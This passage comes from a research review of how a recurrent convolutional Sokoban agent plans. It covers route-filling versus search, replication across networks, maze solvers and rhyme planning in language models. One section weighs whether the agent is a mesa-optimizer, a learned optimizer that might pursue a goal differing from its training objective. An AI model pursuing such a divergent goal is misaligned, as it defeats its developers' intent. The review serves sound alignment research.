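Selection is the best-supported component, because removing the weights between two directions left both routes active. Taufeeque and colleagues also found inhibition between directions in most of their four other DRC(3,3) networks.

They traced its development through training by comparing the average weight from each direction to itself with the average weight between different directions:

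$$\frac{\text{self}-\text{cross}}{|\text{self}|+|\text{cross}|}$$

This measure rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training run. The researchers describe this as a rapid transition, but the measure exaggerates how sudden it was. It equals +1 whenever the self weight is positive and the cross weight is negative, whatever their size, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score the same as the final weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The right signs appeared early, but the mechanism continued to strengthen for much longer.

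### Filling in routes or searching

Those who doubt that the agent searches can explain most of these findings with a few local rules. The network adds a square to a route if the next square is on it, removes the square if the way ahead is blocked, and keeps only the strongest direction for each square. Such a network can fill in a good route without representing any plan as a whole or comparing two plans. This would explain why the agent sometimes misses a new shortcut, picks a longer route if that one is stronger, and sends two boxes to the same target.

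Local rules can also carry out a search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. On a grid, each square can do this by passing a signal to its neighbours. The first route to reach the goal is the shortest, so the algorithm doesn't need to compare the lengths of finished routes. The DRC also chooses the first route to connect, and this is no reason to deny that it searches.

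The case for search is also stronger than a comparison with simple route-filling suggests. The network revised a route before the agent acted on it, as a search algorithm would, both when it backed out of the dead end on the 20×20 level and when it changed its first push in the corridor levels.

Breadth-first search has two advantages that nobody has shown in the DRC. First, it records the positions it has explored, so with enough time and memory it will find a solution if one exists. The DRC can lose a working plan when it computes for too long. Second, breadth-first search explores positions of the whole board, whereas finding a path for one box is only part of the puzzle.

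It is therefore reasonable to say that the network searches for routes for individual boxes, in a limited and unfamiliar way. The evidence doesn't show that it searches through complete solutions to a level, but doesn't rule this out either, because the unlabelled channels and the rules for ordering boxes remain largely unexplained.

Researchers could test whether the network considers how routes combine by using levels where box A has two equally long routes to its target, only one of which leaves room for box B later. If the network only fills in routes for each box separately, it should often choose the wrong one. If it chooses correctly even when the conflict is far from both routes and unlike anything in training, it must be considering how the routes combine.

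Whether the agent plans depends on which definition one uses.

| Definition | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Planning by behaviour, Guez and colleagues | Largely yes |
| Causally represented plan, Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes for box routes, with weaker evidence for walking routes |
| Planning as forming, evaluating and using plans, Bush and colleagues | Yes, if rejecting unworkable routes counts as evaluation |
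| Search, Taufeeque and colleagues | Partly for single-box routes, not shown for whole plans |

Bush and colleagues give a stricter version of the Cambridge definition in an appendix than in their main text, requiring an agent to arrive at its plan by evaluating different possible plans. This requirement is close to FAR.AI's definition of search, and the agent meets it only if competing routes for one box count as different plans.

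### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim to have settled a question about learned goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for plans, strategies or outputs that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water well, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching for a good design.

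Training a neural network is also a search, for weights that perform well. If the trained network itself searches for good plans, it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues worried that its objective might differ from the training objective, so that it would competently pursue the wrong goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers (ones that act in an environment) exist. As evidence, they cite the DRC's planning process and what they call its learned value function. They note that this function ignores plan length even though the training reward penalizes every step, but they consider the difference harmless. An earlier candidate was a transformer that seems to perform linear regression on examples in its input, but they don't consider its behaviour agentic.

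The claim depends first on whether the DRC searches. Its competition between routes may count as search, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a search through complete solutions. But the claim is stronger than the description of the algorithm as "planning-like", and it doesn't fit well with the same team's earlier doubts about search.

The agent must also represent an objective explicitly, and the evidence for this is weaker. A\* has a separate test for whether it has reached the goal, so a programmer can make the same algorithm move boxes somewhere else by changing that test. In the DRC, the goal seems to be built into the weights that detect targets and start routes beside them. Nobody has shown that the goal can be changed without changing the rest of the planning mechanism. The network may have weights that lead boxes to targets but no objective by which it scores its plans.

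Search doesn't require a changeable objective. A chess program with a fixed scoring rule still searches for moves that score well. The DRC has channels that mark the targets, and it builds routes to them wherever they are on the board. But marking the targets is different from scoring plans by how well they reach them. The path-channel activations are the best candidate for such a score, and they don't reliably rank one workable route above another.

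The difference from the training reward doesn't show that the network has a separate goal either. If the network usually takes shorter routes only because they connect first, its indifference to length may be a side effect of how it builds routes. The agent that endlessly swaps two boxes on one target looks more like it is pursuing its own goal, since its reward keeps falling, but it may just be failing to coordinate the two routes.

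Researchers could directly test whether the network's goal is separate from its means of reaching it by erasing the activations that mark a real target and writing the same pattern at an empty square. If the network then planned a route to that square and the agent delivered a box there, the two would be at least partly separate. Researchers would still need to show that the network uses this goal to score alternative plans. For now, the DRC is a plausible partial example of a mesa-optimizer, but it doesn't settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

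## Other networks, other games and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from DRC(3,3) networks playing Sokoban, and the weight analysis comes mainly from one trained network. Researchers have looked for the same features in retrained copies, networks of other shapes, other games and language models. There is less evidence for networks and tasks that differ more from the original.

### Retrained copies and other shapes

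Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method to label the channels of their four other DRC(3,3) networks. The method labels a channel if the channel's AUC for predicting box or agent moves in a given direction is above 0.95, allowing for offsets and reversed signs. A channel is long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than it predicts the next move.

| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Of these, short-term | Of these, long-term | Grid next-action | Pooled next-action |
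|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The networks are clearly alike, but the counts are rough because the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels on the main network with an F1 score of only 73.7%.

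The weights are stronger evidence than the counts, because the method selects channels for what they predict, which doesn't guarantee that the kernels between them extend routes. In all four new networks, the average kernels carried activation forward and backward along a route, and most of the networks also had inhibition between directions. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not repeat their interventions on these networks or compare the kernels for turns. The evidence that negative values prune routes at obstacles therefore still comes from one network.

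FAR.AI also studied a DRC(1,1). Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 score of 72.3% for its box-direction probe on medium levels, although a figure caption in their paper gives 60%. The probe predicts pushes in the near future well but is worse at distant pushes than the DRC(3,3)'s probe. This may be because the DRC(1,1) makes only one layer update per step, while the DRC(3,3) makes nine, so its routes grow more slowly.

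The smaller network's plans also become longer and more accurate with thinking time. It also paces, and thinking steps remove over 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for the DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues think the figure is lower because more of its cycles are accidental. Another possible explanation is that its plans are still incomplete after the thinking steps, so pacing would still be useful.

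The later paper gives solve rates for both networks with and without six thinking steps.

| Network | Levels | Solved without | Solved with | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% | 57% |
| DRC(3,3) | Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% | 20% |
| DRC(3,3) | Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% | 12% |
| DRC(1,1) | Unfiltered | 89.4% | 92.6% | 30% |
| DRC(1,1) | Medium | 28.1% | 33.9% | 8% |
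| DRC(1,1) | Hard | 7.8% | 9.8% | 2% |

On medium levels, the DRC(1,1) gains more percentage points than the larger network, but only because it fails so many more levels to begin with. Thinking time removes a smaller share of its failures at every grade. (The 57% for the DRC(3,3) represents only about four levels.)

Bush and colleagues at Cambridge also looked for plans in their DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), which make as many layer updates per step as the DRC(3,3). They decoded box and agent directions from both, and the decoded plans improved over five thinking steps. The DRC(9,1) result shows that a network can form such plans without repeating its layers within a step.

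The DRC(9,1) represents its plan clearly in only a few layers, with box directions in layers 6 to 8 and agent directions in layers 8 and 9. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, it also takes more steps than the other two networks to complete a plan. This makes sense if only those layers extend the routes, since each of them runs once per step.

Edits to the plan redirected both networks, although the probe weights had to be four times as strong in the DRC(9,1). In that network, edits to the box plan worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer 6 can change it.

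### Plans in networks without memory

Both groups also examined ResNets, which keep no memory from one step to the next. FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks of layers. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on all the layers together, using 1,024 numbers per square. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% and correctly predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps before they happened.

The ResNet probe's score is close to the 86.4% for the DRC(3,3), but the two are not directly comparable because the ResNet's probe had about five times as many inputs per square and was tested on medium levels rather than hard ones. Probes on single layers of the ResNet scored at most 63.9%, so it seems to store different parts of its plan in different layers.

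The two networks differ more in how their plans change over time. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every step, so the plan doesn't improve as the game goes on, even if the agent waits or paces.

A network can thus hold a long plan without being able to improve it over time. Since plans can be decoded even from networks without recurrence, a high probe score is not evidence that a network refines its plans from step to step. For the DRC, that evidence has to come from the effect of thinking time and from how its plan changes.

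The ResNet can still improve its plan within a single step, as activations pass from layer to layer. In the Cambridge group's 24-block ResNet, single-square probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for agent directions up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's.

In one level, the plan decoded from the ResNet's first block sends two boxes to the same target. Later blocks redirect the lower box, because the upper one can't reach any other target. Routes also seem to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, as they do in the DRC. Convolutional networks may tend to solve Sokoban this way whether or not they have memory. However, this level is one of only four that Bush and colleagues show, and the ResNet found a successful plan by its tenth block in just two of them.

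FAR.AI tested its ResNet only with probes, although the paper's introduction mentions a "causal plan representation" in this network. The Cambridge group also edited its ResNet's plans. The edits were very successful in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. This may be because the network forms an initial plan early and then refines it.

### Mini PacMan

The Cambridge group also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a grid game in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, it can eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. The mazes are 13×13 and randomly generated. The agent trained for 250 million steps, as in Sokoban.

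The group first used the agent-direction label from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the game, and found little evidence that the network represented it. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode where the agent would go in the next 16 steps. The original label was probably a poor fit for this game. The agent has to visit nearly every square to eat all the food, and it can't plan its whole route in advance because the ghosts keep forcing it to change course.

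Single-square probes predicted fairly well whether the agent would visit a square in the next 16 steps, but predicting the direction required probes that covered the surrounding 3×3 patch. The network may represent only which squares the agent will visit, or it may encode the direction across neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded squares usually form connected paths, often leading to a power pill or a ghost that the agent can eat. The plans change more than in Sokoban, and the agent seems to consider several at once. Bush and colleagues call the probing results "very preliminary". They tried several labels before one worked, and they didn't edit the plans to see whether the agent would follow them. The results suggest that a DRC can represent its near future in another grid game, but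 they don't yet suggest that it uses this information to choose its moves.

### Mazes

Maze-solving networks provide clearer evidence of what a recurrent convolutional network can learn, although they are trained on correct solutions instead of rewards. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) reported that recurrent networks trained on small mazes solved larger ones better than feedforward networks did, and that running the recurrent networks for more iterations improved their performance further.

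*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested how well networks solve mazes unlike those they trained on. One network, DT-Net, trained only on 9×9 mazes with a single path between any two points. With 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99×99. Extra iterations never reduced its accuracy, whereas too many thinking steps can make FAR.AI's DRC lose a working plan. This difference may come from training, because DT-Net trained with varying numbers of iterations and the DRC always had three ticks per step.

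DT-Net did much worse when the mazes changed in other ways. In training, the start was always at a dead end. When it could be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell rapidly when the mazes contained loops, and running the network for longer didn't help.

DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops show what it had learned. FAR.AI's earlier maze network seemed to work by filling in dead ends until only the solution was left. Knutson and colleagues wrote a program that does this and found that its output matched DT-Net's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the program gives a wrong answer. A loop has no dead end, so the program leaves the whole loop in its solution, as does DT-Net.

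DT-Net doesn't match dead-end filling completely, because it also fails some mazes that dead-end filling would solve, such as those with several ways out of the start. In the original version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues emphasized that these abilities were "less robust than previously suggested", and Taufeeque and colleagues cite that version as arguing that such networks fail to implement correct algorithms. The revised version concludes more favourably that DT-Net has approximately learned dead-end filling.

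Adding loops to even a small share of the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their errors also no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. Training on more varied problems may therefore produce networks that are more capable but harder to understand.

DT-Net's hidden state also often fails to settle. In 98 of 100 59×59 mazes, it ended up alternating between two states, although its answers were correct. A changing hidden state therefore doesn't prove that a network is still making progress, which is a reason to measure the DRC's decoded plan as well as the activity in its memory.

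Dead-end filling isn't enough when a maze has many routes, as a Sokoban level usually does. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a small model called CRAM that also learned to fill dead ends in mazes with one solution. It solved none of the mazes with many shortest paths, because it had nowhere to store distances. With an extra layer that could hold something like the distance to the goal, it solved 99.9% of them. The DRC has no known equivalent of this layer, which may be why researchers could get it to choose a longer route.

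### What makes Sokoban favourable

Several features of Sokoban make it easier for a DRC to learn to plan. The agent always sees the whole board, so it can use its memory to store unfinished routes. Unlike in Mini PacMan, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a long-term plan can stay valid.

The rules are also local, since whether a box can move depends mostly on the squares beside it. The same rules apply everywhere on the board, so one small convolution kernel can represent a push at any position. Bush and colleagues add that Sokoban is unusually well suited to planning from both ends because its boxes and targets are obvious places to start, which many games lack.

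Because mistakes in Sokoban can be irreversible, training may favour a network that completes its plan before it pushes a box. The 900,000 generated levels make it hard to succeed by memorizing solutions.

Research on mazes suggests that the match between the board and the network's memory matters a great deal. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) notes that mazes can be easy when a network only has to mark the path on a grid of the same size. To make the task harder, its version requires a list of moves and doesn't tell the network where in the image each feature is. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) reports that the original model got the whole route right on 37.4% of 39×39 mazes of this kind. The paper's newer model averaged 61.6% with 50 internal steps, and its best training run reached 90.7%.

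DT-Net solved much larger mazes perfectly by marking squares. This format probably explains some of the gap, but the networks and their training differ in too many other ways to attribute all of it to the format.

Nobody has varied these features of Sokoban one at a time. An experiment could isolate the role of the grid by scrambling the squares of every board in the same way before they are given to the network. The game would be the same, but squares that are neighbours in the game would no longer be neighbours in the network's memory. If a DRC trained on these boards still formed plans, the grid would matter less than it seems to.

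The methods are less specific to Sokoban than the findings. Bush and colleagues describe how the methods could apply to Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Researchers could probe for the bricks that the agent will remove over the next ten hits, check whether those bricks form a tunnel, and edit the plan to move the tunnel elsewhere. In a network without a spatial layout, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once, and a linear probe might not be able to read the plan.

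Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate whether the network could plan more broadly.

### Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is trained to predict the next token, but it may do this better if it has already worked out what will come later in the text. Researchers often use rhymes to test whether models plan ahead in this way, because the rhyming word comes at the end of a line and the earlier words have to lead up to it.

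*What's the plan?* (2026) divides the planning of rhymes by language models into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyming word before writing it. In backward planning, this representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found evidence of backward planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The results for other models conflict. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, solves the rhyming task by improvising. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found no backward planning in poetry, even in the large models it tested. However, it found both forward and backward planning in prose when researchers steered models toward particular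 words. Both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

Part of the conflict may come from what the experiments test. If researchers add a representation of a word to a language model and the model writes toward that word, it can use such a plan, but it may not form one by itself. Experiments that wrote a route into the Sokoban network's memory had the same limitation, but researchers could also watch that network build routes without help.

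*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between where in the network a probe can detect information about future text and where changing that information changes the output. Researchers need to test both. FAR.AI's next-box probe, for example, predicted fairly well, but edits made with it rarely worked.

It is also unclear how far ahead language models plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes the evidence for planning during text generation as limited and mostly short-term. To investigate whether models compare alternatives, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines whether they keep track of different ways the text could continue. This is close to the question of whether the DRC searches.

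Extra computation works differently in language models. Most language models use a standard transformer, which runs a fixed number of layers for each token. Later tokens can use results from earlier ones, but each layer can draw only on results from the layers below it, so no chain of hidden computation can be longer than the number of layers. The DRC has no such limit because its memory carries over from step to step.

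A transformer can overcome the limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's revised plans to the self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reason in text. Both use extra computation to revise an earlier answer. But DeepSeek-R1 makes its corrections in writing, so these corrections don't show that it also revises an internal plan.

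Another solution is to reuse layers, as Geiping and colleagues (2025) do in a language model with "recurrent depth". This is more like the DRC's repeated ticks, since the model can compute for longer without writing anything. Researchers could test whether it uses the time in the same way by decoding its plan after each repetition and checking whether the plan improves, as the Sokoban groups did.

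Language models therefore also benefit from extra computation, and researchers can study them with the same basic method of decoding a plan, changing it and watching the result. But most of the conditions that made this method so informative in Sokoban are missing. The DRC has about 1.3 million parameters, and the open-weight models in *What's the plan?* have roughly 800 to 25,000 times as many. Researchers could also inspect all 96 of the DRC's hidden-state channels by eye and interpret most of them by comparing them with the board, whereas a language model's activations have no such map to be compared with.

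In Sokoban, researchers also know what the agent is trying to do and can list every move it might plan. With text, they have to guess which future word or idea a model might represent before they can train a probe to find it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* criticizes earlier probe studies, including those on Sokoban, for assuming a fixed planning distance, needing probes designed for each task, or working only in narrow domains. The Cambridge group had to find a new label before its probes worked even in Mini PacMan, which is also played on a small grid with few possible moves.
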